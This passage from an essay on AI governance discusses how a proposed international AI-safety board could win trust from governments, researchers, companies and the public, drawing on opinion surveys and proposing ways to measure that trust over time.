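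The survey is about scientists in general, and many people may think differently about scientists who build AI. Two older surveys asked about AI directly. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted to develop AI. University researchers and the US military came first, and about half of respondents had at least a fair amount of confidence in each. Scientific organisations and most technology companies came next, ahead of the UN. The following year Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. They had high trust in international and scientific organisations, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in militaries and Chinese technology companies.

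Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and opinions of particular companies have surely changed since. The two groups' disagreement about the military may well have lasted, because it reflects what each group wants AI to be used for. A defence scientist on the board might reassure many American voters but put off the researchers the laboratory hopes to hire.

### Four audiences

A board needs the trust of governments, scientists, companies and the public, and each group has different interests at stake. The experiments cover only the public. Surveys suggest that political and business leaders also consider an international organisation more legitimate when they think it is democratic, effective and fair, but leaders who like an organisation may rate it highly on everything. Governments' votes are better evidence. Ukraine abstained in the vote on the UN's AI panel because of one Russian member, and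 would have done so however balanced the other 39 members were.

Seats for many nationalities are therefore mainly a way to win over governments. The public may hardly notice them, and some scientists will resent them if a better-qualified colleague loses a seat to someone from an unrepresented region. The founders can defend the rule more honestly as necessary for getting governments to join than as something citizens have asked for.

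Openness helps the board gain the trust of the public and of researchers who want to know why it turned them down, but it can make companies trust the board less. If the board discussed the weaknesses of an unreleased model in public, the company that lent the model would be unlikely to lend another. The board could hold those discussions in private and publish the decision, the votes and the reasons a few months later, with a note of what it had left out and why. Companies would still take some risk, and the public would have to accept not seeing everything.

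Excluding current company employees has similar drawbacks. It addresses the concerns of critics who doubted the UN panel's independence, but engineers at the companies may conclude that the board does not understand their work. Appointing former employees only partly solves this problem, since critics may suspect them of loyalty to old colleagues, and their knowledge will be out of date after a few years away.

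The audiences also disagree about speed. Efficient decisions raised public confidence about as much as open ones did, and scientists and companies dislike waiting. But governments will trust the body more if they can demand a second safety review, and every such right slows it down. Deadlines for the reviews would limit the delay. When a model is dangerous, though, keeping governments' trust matters more than sparing researchers the wait.

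### From stated attitudes to real reliance

Trust means relying on the board's judgement without checking it, and few of these studies measure anything close to this. A survey respondent risks nothing by saying she trusts an imaginary committee. The 68-country survey separately measured willingness to depend on scientists. People who were more willing rated scientists as more trustworthy, but the link was modest. With other attitudes held constant, willingness one standard deviation higher was associated with trust less than a fifth of a standard deviation higher.

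The experiments also give people information they would rarely have otherwise. Someone who has just read that a committee consists of eight men will react to that, but few people could name a member of CERN's Council. The public will learn about a real board mostly from news reports, often after something has gone wrong, and from politicians with their own reasons to praise or attack it.

Another difficulty is that most experiments measure opinion within minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts a week. *Public opinion and international organizations*, the introduction to a collection of recent research, describes a 2025 study as rare for questioning citizens over several years. The collection also includes experiments on social media, where people come across messages in a more ordinary setting.

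The founders can use this evidence to rule out an all-male board and to justify publishing how the body makes decisions. The evidence is too weak to help them choose between two seat formulas or predict whether China's government would accept a safety finding from a board with an American chair.

### Measuring trust before and after appointment

A new body can fill some of these gaps. Before anyone nominates candidates, it could survey people in its member countries about several possible boards, varying what earlier experiments left out, such as the number of nationalities or the presence of former company employees. The survey should describe types of member without naming anyone, so that it does not measure the popularity of individuals. It should also present a decision that respondents are likely to dislike, since a board's composition seems to matter most in such cases.

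The number of people this takes depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two versions of the board, at the usual level of significance, each version needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people. For a difference of 0.2, that is about 390 people per version, or roughly 1,600 in each country for four versions. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many. Governments, companies and AI researchers are too few for this method, so interviews with 20 or 30 people from each would be more useful.

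The body should run a short survey before it announces the board's names, then repeat it three months later and every year after. It should track changes within each country instead of ranking countries, because scores are hard to compare between countries. It should also ask about a similar institution, such as CERN. If confidence in the board fell by six percentage points in a year and confidence in CERN fell by four, most of the fall would probably reflect a general change in attitudes to science. An outside organisation should run the survey and publish every result, since a director would be tempted to release only the good ones.

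What people do is better evidence of trust than what they say, although each sign of it can mislead:

| Audience | Sign that it relies on the board | Why the sign could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | They act on a safety finding without ordering their own tests | A small country may have nobody who could run the tests |
| Scientists | They apply again for computing time after a rejection | They may have no other access to large computers |
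| Companies | They hand over unreleased models for testing | A law may require it |
| Public | People accept a decision they dislike, according to the yearly survey | Many may never have heard of the board |

The body can gauge trust better by looking at those who have a choice. An application to the laboratory from a researcher in California who could use her own university's computers is better evidence of trust than one from a researcher in Kampala who has no alternative. Likewise, a government's response to the board's safety findings is better evidence if that government has its own testing institute and could rely on that instead.

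The founders should not treat a high score as the goal, because people can trust a board that does not deserve it. The outside organisation should repeat its survey soon after the board admits a serious mistake, such as approving a model that turned out to be unsafe. Confidence ought to fall among people who have heard about the mistake. If it does not, their trust depends little on how well the board does its job.
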